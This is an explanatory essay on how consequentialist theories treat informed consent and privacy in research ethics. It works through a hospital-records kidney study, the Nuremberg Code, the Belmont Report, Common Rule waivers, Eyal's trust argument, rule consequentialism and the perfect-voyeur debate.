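# Consequentialism in research ethics: how outcome-based reasoning treats privacy and consent

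## What are consequentialism, informed consent and privacy?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act or rule is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. Research ethics concerns how scientists may treat the people they study. Two of its central requirements are that researchers get informed consent from those people and respect their privacy. Consequentialists have their own reasons for following both requirements, and for sometimes setting them aside, although teachers often present the requirements as protections against outcome-based reasoning.

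Suppose a hospital group holds the records of a million patients. A researcher suspects that a common blood-pressure drug damages the kidneys of a few people who take it. The records would probably show whether she is right, and she could read them all without asking anyone. The study would not change anyone's treatment, and most of the patients would never hear of it. Asking them first would take years, and some have moved away or died.

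A consequentialist would look first at the likely outcomes: how many kidneys the study could save, how likely the records are to leak, what a leak would do to the patients, and whether running the study another way would have better results. Someone who thinks in terms of rights would start with the patients, who told these things to a doctor in order to get treatment. If that gives them a claim that nobody else reads their files without permission, the study's usefulness does not remove it. A virtue ethicist would first ask whether an honest and discreet person in the researcher's place would read the files. All three might well agree that she should delete the names, for instance, though for different reasons.

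### What consequentialists add up

Consequentialism comes in many versions because philosophers can accept some of its claims and reject others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong divides the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. The claims that matter most for research ethics concern what is good, how to add up goods across people, and how to treat uncertainty.

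Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Others list several things that make a life go well, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy (deciding for oneself).

The choice bears directly on the hospital records. Suppose the researcher reads a patient's file, nothing leaks, and the patient never finds out. A hedonist can find no harm to the patient in that, since he feels nothing. On the desire theory, as Brad Hooker sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), the fulfillment of a desire benefits even a person who never learns of it, and it seems to follow that the thwarting of one can harm a person who never learns of that either. Hooker adds that some desires are too remote from a person's own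 life to count: if I want starving people far away to get food, their getting it does not make *me* better off. But the wish to keep one's medical history to oneself is hardly remote in that way. And if autonomy is on the list of goods, the patient may have lost something simply because nobody asked him. So consequentialists who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about whether it contains a harm. (Whether privacy belongs on the list in its own right is a further dispute.)

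Utilitarianism is the consequentialist view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, with everyone's well-being counted equally. Other consequentialists add goods such as fairness or respect for rights. Sinnott-Armstrong describes one such theory, a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people should minimize violations of rights. It sounds like rights-based ethics, but it would permit one violation to prevent several others. Hooker objects that a consequentialist who just adds rights to the list of goods has not explained why rights matter.

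Utilitarians then add up the benefits and harms, counting a benefit or harm to one person the same as an equal one to anyone else. People often shorten this to "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", which Sinnott-Armstrong calls misleading. A study could bring a tiny gain to nearly all of the million patients and still make things worse overall if a leak ruined the lives of a few hundred.

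However, the sum doesn't reflect how well-being is distributed. Hooker gives the example of a society where 10,000 people have 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 people have 10 each, a total of 1,010,000. If the worse-off group rises to 8 and the others drop to 9, the total falls to 980,000. A utilitarian therefore has to prefer the first arrangement, but many people find the second one better. Prioritarians can agree with them because they give extra weight to the well-being of the badly off. If each unit for the worse-off group counts five times, the first total becomes 1,050,000 and the second 1,300,000. Hooker worries that nobody has a principled way to choose this weight. The issue matters in research because the people who bear a study's burdens have often been poor or sick already.

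Nobody knows in advance how a study will turn out, so most practical reasoning of this kind uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the kidney study has a one in five chance of a finding that spares 500 people kidney failure. The expected gain is 0.2 × 500 = 100 cases avoided. Suppose also that the chance of a leak is one in a thousand, and that a leak would expose all million patients and harm each of them, on average, a thousandth as much as kidney failure would. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1, or the equivalent of one case. The expected net benefit is therefore 99 cases, and it would stay positive until the chance of a leak reached one in ten.

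Even if the balance is positive, the researcher has to compare her plan with the alternatives. If she could delete the names without weakening the study, and this cut the harm of a leak to a tenth, the expected value would rise to 99.9, and reading the files with the names on would be the worse choice. This calculation assumes that an exposed record is a thousandth as bad as kidney failure, which is hard to know. Sinnott-Armstrong reports that philosophers have proposed many ways of comparing gains and losses between people, and that all of them have been criticized.

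Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* distinguishes consequentialists who judge by actual consequences from those who judge by expected value. If an unlikely data leak happens, the first group will call the study wrong, while the second may still call it right. A committee has to decide before the study begins, so it can only consider expected consequences.

### Acts, rules and methods of deciding

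Act consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcomes. Suppose the best rule on hospital records requires researchers to get a committee's permission before reading them. The researcher skips the committee, reads the files, saves the kidneys and harms nobody, and nothing else she could have done would have turned out better. An act consequentialist who judges by actual outcomes must say she acted rightly. A rule consequentialist can say she acted wrongly, because the rule has to work for all researchers who might be tempted to skip the committee, including careless ones.

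It would be a mistake to conclude that act consequentialists want her to do the sum at her desk. What makes an act right is one question and how people should decide what to do is another, and as Hooker's encyclopedia entry notes, consequentialists almost never defend case-by-case calculation as a general answer to the second. He gives four reasons, and they fit the researcher uncomfortably well:

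- She often lacks detailed information about the consequences. (How likely is a leak, really?)
- Getting the information may cost more than the decision is worth.
- She may get the sum wrong, especially where her own interests bias her, and she wants to publish.
- If people know that others will lie, steal or break promises whenever a private calculation favors it, they may stop trusting one another.

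The last reason is more controversial than the others. Hooker cites philosophers who argue that trust would break down in a society of people who decide by calculating consequences, but also cites Peter Singer and David Lewis, who disagree.

Most act consequentialists therefore recommend that people normally decide by rules, such as "don't break your promises". Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses the term "indirect utilitarianism" for a view that separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure in this way. So an act consequentialist and a rule consequentialist on the same ethics committee, the body that must approve research on people, could vote the same way on nearly every application. They would disagree in the rare case where breaking a good rule really would have done more good.

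### Rights and character

Rights-based ethics, also called deontology in this debate, starts from the idea that people have claims that others may not override merely to produce more good. The standard example is a promise, which a classic utilitarian thinks is wrong to break because of the effects on people afterwards, while a deontologist thinks the promise itself counts. A confidence works in much the same way. A patient who told her doctor something on the understanding that it would go no further has a claim that doesn't depend on what happens next. Such claims need not be absolute, since many rights theorists let a right give way to prevent a catastrophe, and the person who holds a right can usually waive it, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon cut her. Rights theorists disagree about where these claims come from. Some appeal to Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends in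 themselves and never mere means. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts, appeal to John Locke's idea that each person has a property in himself.

Virtue ethics explains right conduct in terms of good character, such as honesty and discretion. Two researchers could run the same search on the same database with the same permission, one out of concern for kidney patients and the other hoping to find a neighbor's file. If the neighbor is not in the database, the outcomes are identical, and it is not obvious that anyone's rights have been violated. A virtue ethicist can still criticize the second researcher's character. Some writers explain consent in similar terms, as a way for a trustworthy doctor to honor the trust a patient has already placed in her. The encyclopedia entry on informed consent raises the objection that this account has trouble with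 strangers, who also need a person's permission before they touch him, and the researcher with the million records is a stranger to nearly all of the patients.

### Consent, privacy and confidentiality

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who is able to decide and who has received and understands the relevant information. The encyclopedia entry adds that one person consents to another person's doing something *under a certain description*. A patient who let a nurse draw blood for a diabetes test agreed to that test, but it is a stretch to say that he also agreed to a kidney study nine years later. The kidney study is entirely secondary use, which means research on data first collected for another purpose, such as treatment.

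Privacy is the condition of others not having access to one's personal information or space, or of others not controlling it. Which definition is correct is disputed. They give different answers when the researcher has the password to the patients' files but has not yet opened one. On the first definition, the patients' privacy is intact because nobody has accessed their files. On the second, they have already lost some privacy because what happens to their files now depends on her.

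Confidentiality is narrower than privacy, because it is only the duty not to pass on personal information that one has been entrusted with. A doctor who gossips about a patient breaches it. A thief who breaks into the hospital's server invades the patients' privacy but does not breach confidentiality, since nobody entrusted him with the information. Similarly, a researcher who reads files she had no business reading, and then tells nobody, invades privacy without breaching confidentiality.

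### What the research codes require

The modern codes of research ethics begin with the trial of Nazi doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judges set out ten principles, now known as *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). They observed in the preamble that defenders of human experiments appeal to results "for the good of society" that no other method could yield. They did not reject this appeal, but they put consent before it. The first principle begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, must be free of force, fraud and pressure, and must know enough about the experiment and its hazards to make an enlightened decision.

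Several of the other nine principles concern outcomes. The experiment must promise useful results that researchers could not get in another way, and its risks may not exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. The code therefore includes weighing benefits against risks, but only where the subject has already agreed. The judges were thinking of physical experiments and gave no guidance for researchers who only read people's files.

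The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. The 2024 text states that medical research serves to generate knowledge and improve health, but that these purposes can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. Read strictly, this means that no amount of benefit could justify overriding those rights and interests, which is hard to reconcile with act consequentialism as a standard of rightness. But the declaration also allows studies whose importance outweighs the risks and burdens to participants, so it does not forbid every study that leaves someone slightly worse off. A rule consequentialist could also accept the priority of participants' rights and interests if doctors who follow it do more good over time than doctors who don't.

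In the United States, a national commission set out three principles in the Belmont Report of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. *Respect for persons* means treating people as autonomous and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished, and it requires informed consent. *Beneficence* means doing no harm, and maximizing possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. It requires assessing risks and benefits. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains, and it governs the selection of subjects. The commissioners had the recent Tuskegee study in mind when they wrote about justice. Researchers in that study withheld effective treatment from disadvantaged Black men with syphilis so as not to interrupt the project.

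These principles served as a foundation for the Common Rule, the US regulation that covers federally supported research on people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), federal agencies first published it in 1991 and left it almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, has to approve each study that is not exempt, and researchers normally have to get informed consent. Where appropriate, the committee also has to check that the plan protects subjects' privacy and keeps data confidential. The regulation gives a medical record as its example of private information.

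A committee may nevertheless grant a waiver of consent, that is, permission to do a study without asking the people in it. Under the general waiver provision in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it has to find and document that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if the research uses identifiable private information or biospecimens (such as stored blood), researchers could not practicably do it with material that does not identify anyone;
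4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

Minimal risk means that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than those of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a committee reviewing the kidney study would have to judge whether the chance of a leak, and the damage it would do, are no greater than those everyday risks.

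None of the five conditions concerns the size of the expected benefit. A committee weighs that separately, when it decides whether to approve the study, but a study with more than minimal risk cannot get this waiver however many lives it might save. An act consequentialist would find that odd as an account of what is right, but it is much easier to defend as a rule for busy committees to follow. The word "rights" in the fourth condition also leaves room for objections that have nothing to do with harm.

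Since the 2017 revision, researchers have been able to ask for broad consent, which covers storage and future research that the form describes only in general terms. If a person refuses broad consent, a committee cannot later waive consent for storing her identifiable information or using it in secondary research, however harmless the study is. People who were never asked do not have this protection.

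Much research on records does not need the Common Rule's waiver. The Common Rule does not apply to information from which researchers cannot readily tell who the subject is, and it counts only living people as human subjects. It also exempts secondary research on identifiable health information when a separate federal health privacy rule governs that research. That rule requires either the patient's authorization or a waiver of it. Which rules apply to the million records therefore depends on who holds them and what is in them.

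### Do the principles match the theories?

In the *Two ethical frameworks* section of *Bit by Bit*, his textbook on social research, the sociologist Matthew Salganik traces beneficence to consequentialism and respect for persons to deontology. A consequentialist values consent because it helps to prevent harm to participants, and a deontologist values it because researchers owe respect to people's autonomy. Salganik suggests that when a study carries no risk, a pure consequentialist might be willing to waive consent and a pure deontologist might not. He describes the idea that deontologists focus on means and consequentialists on ends as "quick and crude", and he thinks that most social researchers blend the two theories.

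This first sketch explains why arguments between a researcher who talks about benefits and a critic who talks about permission so often go nowhere. But it doesn't fit the Belmont Report very well, because the report's account of beneficence contains a good deal of deontology. The report cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that one should not injure one person regardless of the benefits to others, which no act consequentialist could accept as a standard of rightness. Its advice on weighing risks and benefits flatly prohibits brutal or inhumane treatment, and it allows the interests of others to justify a risk only if researchers have protected the subjects' rights.

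Respect for persons also takes some account of outcomes. The Belmont Report extends the principle to people who cannot decide for themselves, and bases how much protection they get on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit. The principle's idea of autonomy is also not straightforwardly Kant's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kant was concerned with what a person *could* rationally agree to, whereas a consent form records what someone actually agreed to. A consequentialist can also value actual choices, either as good in themselves or because people tend to know their own interests best.

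Salganik's pure consequentialist, who might waive consent when there is no risk, is an act consequentialist. A rule consequentialist would first ask what happens if researchers in general may decide whether their own studies are harmless. If she expects them to call too many studies harmless, she could require consent, or at least review by an outside committee, even for a study that she agrees will hurt nobody.

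## Why would a consequentialist ask for consent?

The simplest reason is that requiring consent prevents some harm. Researchers may misjudge the risks to participants in their own studies, because wanting results and careers inclines them to play those risks down. People who know the risks and are free to refuse can stay out of studies that would be bad for them. The philosopher Nir Eyal puts this argument from protection first in his entry on informed consent in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a consequentialist of any kind can accept it.

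The argument does not apply to a study that cannot hurt anyone. Suppose a hospital keeps thin slices of tumors removed years ago, and a researcher wants to stain a few hundred of them to look for a protein. She will not touch any patients, and because the slides carry no names and she cannot trace whose they are, she has no secrets to leak. If the only point of consent is to prevent harm, she has no reason to ask for it. Even when studies are risky, an ethics committee could prevent much of the harm by rejecting the dangerous ones.

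US officials proposed in 2011 to require consent for research on specimens like these. According to *Your Tumour Can Save Lives* (2025), an article on Singapore's consent rules, researchers and members of the public strongly opposed the idea, and the 2017 revision of the Common Rule left it out. Plenty of people evidently saw nothing wrong with not asking. (People who comment on federal regulations are hardly a random sample of those with tissue in a freezer.)

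### People as judges of their own good

Eyal quotes John Stuart Mill's line from *On Liberty*: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Writers on medical ethics usually support this claim with a utilitarian argument that also echoes Mill. People generally know what is good for them better than a doctor or researcher does, and they care about it more, so things tend to go better when they have the last word. Doctors learn little in training about a particular patient's other interests, such as whether she would rather spend her last summer at home than in a trial with weekly hospital visits.

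The argument is weaker on strictly medical questions, especially if several doctors agree. Eyal compares the doctors to the juries studied by the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved that a majority is more reliable than any one juror if each is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently. Suppose three doctors each have a 70 percent chance of being right about an operation. The chance that at least two of them are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the patient would have to be right about 78 percent of the time to do as well.

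But doctors who have the same training and know nothing about the patient's life at home are likely to make the same mistakes. Condorcet's theorem is more useful for judging whether a tumor will shrink than whether the shrinkage is worth the treatment. Relatives know more about the second question than doctors do, and Eyal adds that algorithms may one day reliably predict which treatments a patient will be glad to have had. In that case, the best-judge argument would favor the algorithm over the patient.

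The hardest case for the argument is a refusal that is bad for the person refusing. Suppose a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and will die without it. The usual defense is that her good includes her faith, on which doctors are not experts. However, Eyal points out that some Witnesses believe only that they must refuse a transfusion, not that one forced on them would damn them or violate their integrity. Forcing a transfusion on such a patient might leave her alive, blameless and better off by her own standards, since she refused out of obedience rather than a judgment about her own good. Yet it would clearly violate the requirement of informed consent.

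A consequentialist could answer that doctors are bad at judging which refusals are safe to override, so a policy of honoring every refusal leads to the best outcomes overall. This is a plausible defense of the policy, but some patients would still be worse off under it.

### Deciding for oneself as part of a good life

Mill also valued deciding for oneself apart from the quality of the decisions. Other things equal, a life goes better when the person living it runs it. Saying yes or no to what others do with one's body is part of running it. So a researcher who skips the question takes something from the subject, even a subject who would have said yes. Some defenders add that people who make their own choices are less alienated from their lives and deserve more credit for what they do well. Others stress the practical benefits: patients whose treatment fits their values tend to stay satisfied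 and to cooperate with their doctors. (This is no use for the Witness, who will not be around to cooperate.)

The difficulty is that a severe or fatal illness usually takes more from a person's life than a slight loss of control over it does, and having control can also make a life worse. People can agonize over a decision, blame themselves for a bad one, or come under pressure from relatives who would have left them alone if there had been no choice to make. Eyal concludes that no theory of well-being implies that choosing for oneself *always* makes a life better. A consequentialist needs only the claim that it usually does, but this supports only a presumption in favor of asking, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Even that presumption is weak for the tumor slides, since it's hard to believe that staining a slide a woman had forgotten about gives her less control over her life.

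Autonomy also fails to explain why doctors honor some refusals. Eyal describes a man who turns down safe, urgent surgery because of a simple misunderstanding, with no time left to correct it. His refusal isn't an autonomous decision because it is uninformed, but medical practice still forbids a surgeon to strap him to the table and operate.

### Deterring abuse

Some researchers would deceive, coerce or exploit people if they could get away with it. A consent requirement makes this harder because researchers must explain the study and accept refusals. Fewer abuses mean better outcomes, so a consequentialist has reason to require consent.

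A consequentialist can explain more easily than some deontologists why a court or an ethics committee should force other people to get consent, because she counts an abuse as bad whoever commits it. Many deontologists think duties belong to each agent separately. For example, I must not deceive anyone, but I have no general duty to reduce the amount of deceit in the world. Eyal argues that deontologists who hold this view have trouble explaining why anyone should enforce consent on others.

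If requiring consent prevents some deceit but delays a treatment, however, she has to count the resulting illness too, and a serious illness is usually worse than having been deceived. She also has to compare consent with other deterrents. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, suggests that the possibility of an audit may be enough to deter abuse. If any subject can demand a full account of a study, and a bad answer brings severe penalties, the researcher has good reason to behave even if most subjects never ask. In the case of the tumor slides, the hospital could publish a register of every study and let outsiders inspect it. That might deter misuse about as well as writing to thousands of former patients, for far less money.

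### Keeping people's trust

A consequentialist who wants a reason for consent that covers harmless studies will probably turn to trust. Eyal sets out the argument in four steps, which come to this:

1. Medicine and research need public trust, because people who distrust doctors may not seek advice, follow it or take part in studies.
2. So it is usually wrong to endanger that trust.
3. Coercion, deception, manipulation and other violations of informed consent seriously endanger it.
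4. So the standard requirements of informed consent are justified.

He assembled it from the work of several writers, including the Kantian Onora O'Neill, but it needs no Kantian premises. It is attractive because an act can damage trust without harming anyone's health. If a doctor examined a man's testicles for cancer against his will, the examination might be safe, but people who heard about it might still avoid doctors. Trust can also take a long time to recover, as it did after Tuskegee.

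How much a given practice reduces trust is a factual question, and the effect is easy to exaggerate. Eyal points out that we trust particular people to do particular things. Psychology students who learn that an experimenter lied to them may stop believing experimenters but still believe their doctors. The consent process can itself create distrust. In interviews about medical research, some African Americans saw the consent form as a way to protect hospitals from lawsuits, and one said that signing it meant signing away all your rights. Eyal leaves the net effect to empirical research, but he doubts that distrust is so severe that preventing a little more of it would make up for all the health that patients lose by refusing good treatment.

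Trust does not always require a researcher to ask, either. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* (2025) cites studies in which many people wanted to know that they were in a study even when researchers did not need their consent. If former patients want the same, a hospital could keep most of their trust by announcing its research on old tumors, without letting each of them refuse.

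### The violation that nobody discovers

Two objections would remain even if consent turned out to be very good for public trust. The first is that consent seems necessary even when nobody could find out it was missing. Eyal imagines a sleeping patient who has refused a certain drug. A nurse could slip it into his drip without leaving a trace, and nobody outside the medical team would ever know. The drug would probably improve his life. Public trust is not at risk, so the trust argument gives the nurse no reason to hold back. Yet most people think she would be doing wrong, and that the secrecy makes no difference.

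One reply is that the law could not openly permit forced treatment "late at night only", because patients would read it and stay away. Eyal accepts this but says it supports only a duty to have strict laws. It doesn't explain why the nurse should obey them when she is alone.

Another reply, which the bioethicist Dan Wikler suggested to him, is that somebody occasionally *will* find out, and the public will then suspect doctors of doing this all the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drug would give the patient one extra year of health, and that a scandal would make people avoid doctors and lose 50,000 years of health in total. If the chance of discovery is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 50 years, and the nurse should leave the bag alone. The chance would have to be below one in 50,000 for the expected benefit to exceed the expected loss, which would be hard to achieve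 when a whole medical team has to keep the secret.

Hooker thinks that calculations like this often weigh against breaking a rule, because the consequences of discovery are typically so bad, but that still leaves exceptions. Eyal compares the nurse to a perfectly rational egoist who profits from cheating people and profits even more from their trust. If Wikler's reply were right, the egoist would never cheat, however safe it was, which is plainly false. I think Eyal is right, although his point applies to very few real hospitals.

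The other objection concerns who is wronged. If the nurse adds the drug, she seems to wrong the man in the bed, but on the trust argument the people she endangers are future patients who might stay away from doctors. The argument also has an odd implication when she respects his refusal. If his doctors believe the drug would help him and honor his wishes only to protect public trust, then, as Eyal puts the worry, they are abandoning a patient who needs help now for the sake of strangers who may need it later. Commonsense morality usually gives priority to the patient who needs help now. Eyal notes in *Informed consent, the value of trust, and hedons* (2014) that Sissela Bok, one of the writers who inspired the argument, shares some of his skepticism about it.

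### Rules for acts in secret

A rule consequentialist can explain why the nurse should leave the bag alone. She compares the rule "never treat competent patients against their will" with the rule "never do so unless it helps them and nobody will find out". Doctors and nurses would have to be taught the second rule, and patients would hear of it, because a rule that most people accept cannot be kept secret even if a single act can. Anyone on a drip would then have reason to fear being treated against their will while asleep. The strict rule therefore has better consequences, and on this theory it determines both what the nurse may do and what the law should say.

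Critics have long objected that rule consequentialism must collapse into act consequentialism. If an exception would do good, they argue, it should be written into the rule, and so should the next one, until the rule permits every act that would have the best outcome. Hooker replies in his encyclopedia entry that long lists of exceptions tempt people to cheat, worry everybody else and take a lot of effort to teach. In his example, a simple code is worth *n* and a complicated one *n* + 5, but teaching them takes away 1 and 7 respectively. The simple code is therefore better, with a net value of *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2.

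If the theory does not collapse, it faces the charge of incoherence. Suppose the drug would help the sleeping man and the secret would stay secret. The rule consequentialist chose her rule for the good it does, yet she follows it even when breaking it would do more good. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, quotes another philosopher's complaint that this is "rather arbitrary". Anyone who became a consequentialist because she thinks only outcomes matter will find that complaint hard to dismiss.

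Hooker replies that a rule consequentialist need not start from a commitment to producing as much good as possible. She can accept the theory because it fits our moral convictions better than its rivals and gives them a single impartial basis, so she can keep the rule without being incoherent. But one of the convictions the theory has to fit is presumably that nobody may drug a patient who has refused. The theory therefore gives that conviction less independent support than someone who doubts it might have hoped for.

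A related charge is that rule consequentialists worship rules, keeping them even when the result is plainly disastrous. Suppose an epidemic is killing thousands, and the only person whose blood could yield a cure refuses to give a sample. Hooker's best code would include a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules, so his theory could permit taking the blood. He admits that it is unclear what counts as a disaster, and that the answer may depend on which rule one would have to break. Losing the sleeping man's extra year of health surely isn't a disaster, so the rule consequentialist still has to say that he should lose it, and she can't escape that part of the charge.

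The theory can partly explain why the nurse wrongs the patient in particular. The best rule may give each patient a claim against unwanted treatment, so the patient is the one with a complaint if the nurse breaks it. But a rule consequentialist will still justify that claim by what is good for people in general. The best rules also may not require consent for everything. If a rule that lets researchers study anonymous tumor slides without asking would do more good, then under the theory nobody has a claim to be asked.

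### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The British philosopher R. M. Hare made room for firm rules in a different way, by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles learned growing up and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they consider the facts and count everyone's preferences equally to work out which principles it would be best to have and what to do when principles conflict. Like most act consequentialists, Hare wanted people to stick to good principles in everyday life. The London Review of Books observed in its review of his *Moral Thinking* that he had little patience with philosophers who never leave the intuitive level.

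Hare's theory neatly explains the case of the sleeping patient. A good nurse has been trained to find the idea of drugging him repellent, and she doesn't work out the odds. Useful moral training would give us the sense that drugging him is wrong even if nobody found out, because people who felt free to make exceptions in secret would make far too many. That sense is therefore poor evidence that consent matters apart from its consequences. In *Essays on bioethics* (1999), Hare writes of moral intuitions about abortion that the question is "not of what our intuitions are, but of what they ought to be".

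The drawback is that if the drug really would have been best for everyone, the nurse who left it out decided in the right way but did the wrong thing. Hooker finds this sort of split hard to accept, especially when blame is involved. Act consequentialists usually hold that we should blame people when blaming them does good. So if she had added the drug, it might be right to blame her to discourage others, even though adding it was right, which is strange but not contradictory.

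A nurse alone at night is badly placed to leave the intuitive level. An ethics committee has time, several members and less at stake, so it is about as good a setting for critical thinking as research offers. Under Hare's theory, then, it could be right that a researcher should never skip consent on her own judgment, but that the committee may waive it for the tumor slides. This division of labor is sensible, but it protects the intuition about consent only from people who are unlikely to think clearly about it.

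### Autonomy as a good in itself

A consequentialist could instead count autonomy as good in itself. The patient himself then loses something because of the nurse's secret, whether or not he wakes up. This answers both objections to the trust argument without appealing to rules.

It works only if the loss is big enough. To condemn the nurse, a consequentialist has to count one overridden refusal as worse than losing a year of health. To protect a young Jehovah's Witness, she has to count it as worse than losing perhaps fifty years of life. She could say that the loss grows with the importance of the decision, which would also explain why the tumor slides matter so little. But she would need a reason for these weights other than that they give the answers she wants.

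Giving autonomy more weight creates a new problem for a consequentialist, because she should then promote autonomy wherever she can. Dementia destroys people's ability to decide for themselves. If a trial on one unwilling subject would spare a thousand people from dementia, a consequentialist who values autonomy above everything else has a very strong reason to force him into the trial, and that reason gets stronger as she gives autonomy more weight.

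She could block this by holding that people should care more about the refusals they themselves override than about the autonomy that others lose. Hooker objects to this much as he objects to adding rights to the list of goods. He thinks we have a decisive reason to prefer another theory if it fits our convictions equally well with fewer starting points. He also doubts that one's own wrongdoing is worse than the equally bad wrongdoing of two other people. If he is right, a researcher would make things better by overriding one refusal herself if that were the only way to stop two colleagues from each overriding one.

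## Is a loss of privacy bad if nothing else follows from it?

A consequentialist who counts autonomy as good in itself can hold that the sleeping patient loses something when the nurse drugs him, even if he never finds out, and could say the same about privacy. Suppose the kidney researcher opens one man's file with his name still on it and reads that he spent a month in a psychiatric hospital after his divorce. The file is no use to her study. She tells nobody and forgets his name within a week, and he never learns that she read it. If this is bad for him, it can only be because he lost some privacy.

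Philosophers usually approach this question through cases of peeping Toms. Boonin (2017) takes his example from Gay Talese's book *The Voyeur's Motel*, about Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver who reportedly spent decades secretly watching his guests. Foos called this "harmless" because the guests didn't know. Boonin thinks Foos had the wrong view of harm, but not every philosopher agrees.

### The perfect voyeur

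In *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, Tony Doyle (2009) argues that covert watching or listening is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicizes it. Foos's case doesn't qualify, because he told his story to a journalist. A consequentialist can argue that watching someone is wrong only if it makes things worse, which it can do by distressing her or by giving somebody information to use against her. If she never finds out, and the watcher never uses or passes on what he saw, neither happens, so on this view he did nothing wrong. Anyone who disagrees must show either that he made things worse in some other way or that an act can be wrong without making things worse.

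Doyle examines objections from Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor, and thinks all three fail. Benn argues that the spy fails to respect the woman as someone who makes her own choices, because she decides how to behave while believing she is alone, and he knowingly keeps her in that false belief. Nathan thinks of privacy as control, and the woman has lost control over who sees her. Moor connects privacy with people's need for security, and a woman with a stranger at the window isn't secure.

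A defender of the perfect voyeur can ask what difference being watched made to the woman's life. She would have closed the curtains if she had known, but nothing came of leaving them open, and her lack of security never led to an injury. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the voyeur did some hidden damage, but Benn's complaint doesn't depend on damage. Rejecting it because the woman was unharmed assumes that wrongs require harms, which is the point in dispute.

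Doyle also holds that voyeurism can do grave harm once it is detected or publicized, and that to that extent it deserves severe punishment. Suppose two men hide outside two windows on the same night, and one sneezes and is caught. If actual consequences determine whether an act is wrong, only the man who sneezed has done wrong. A consequentialist who judges by expected value can avoid this odd result, because neither man could be sure of staying hidden. But then hardly anyone can rely on Doyle's conclusion when deciding whether to look. The researcher can't be sure of going undetected either, since the hospital's computer may log every file she opens.

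That leaves what Doyle calls the "stubborn intuition" that perfect voyeurism is wrong anyway. He cites R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking*, and Hare could explain this intuition the same way he could explain the nurse's. It is useful to train people to find spying repellent, because spies usually get caught or talk. This may well be true, but a utilitarian should be careful with such explanations. It is also useful for people to believe that suffering is bad, and she doesn't want to explain that belief away.

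Doyle's conclusion has a further unwelcome implication for a hedonist. If being watched does a person no harm, she must still count the viewers' pleasure. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, imagines David, a fashion model so beautiful that people stop to stare at him. A head of government who has just read a treatise on utilitarianism has civil servants film David constantly, against his wishes, for a television channel devoted to him. Suppose instead that the audience is small and discreet and David never finds out. A hedonistic utilitarian then has no harm to weigh against the viewers' enjoyment, so she would have to say that the government *ought* to film him, unless it could do something even better with the cameras. Munch assumes that David has a complaint and looks for the best explanation of it.

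### Harms that nobody feels

One explanation is that people can be worse off without feeling it. Boonin defends this view at length in *Dead Wrong* (2019), a book about whether the dead can be harmed. *David Boonin*, a review by Timmerman (2022), describes how the argument begins with Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be monogamous. Carol secretly cheats, but Bob's experiences are exactly what they would have been if she hadn't. Boonin compares Bob with Rob, whose life is identical except that his partner is faithful. If Rob's life went better than Bob's, hedonism is false, because the two men felt the same things throughout.

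Boonin thinks the best explanation is that Bob wanted Carol to be faithful. On Boonin's principle, an act harms a person if it makes false something that he wants to be true and that is relevant to his life. The psychiatric patient presumably wants it to be true that only the people treating him have read his notes. The researcher makes that false when she opens the file, so on this principle she harms him at that moment, even though she is careful, kind and forgetful.

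Whether she harms the next patient depends on what he wants. Some patients would hate a stranger to read their notes, others would be glad to help with kidney research, and many have never thought about it. The researcher can't tell from the files which patients are which. A desire theorist therefore has a reason to favor asking them, apart from any risk of leaks, because asking is the obvious way to find out whose wishes she would frustrate.

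Boonin's argument also applies to patients who have died. He holds that thwarting a dead man's wish harms the man who had it while alive, much as a later event can make one of his beliefs false. If so, reading the records of the dead can harm them, although only living people are human subjects under the Common Rule.

Timmerman admires the book but thinks it will persuade few philosophers who don't already share Boonin's starting points. That seems right, since a hedonist who is unmoved by the case of Bob will also be unmoved by the case of the psychiatric patient.

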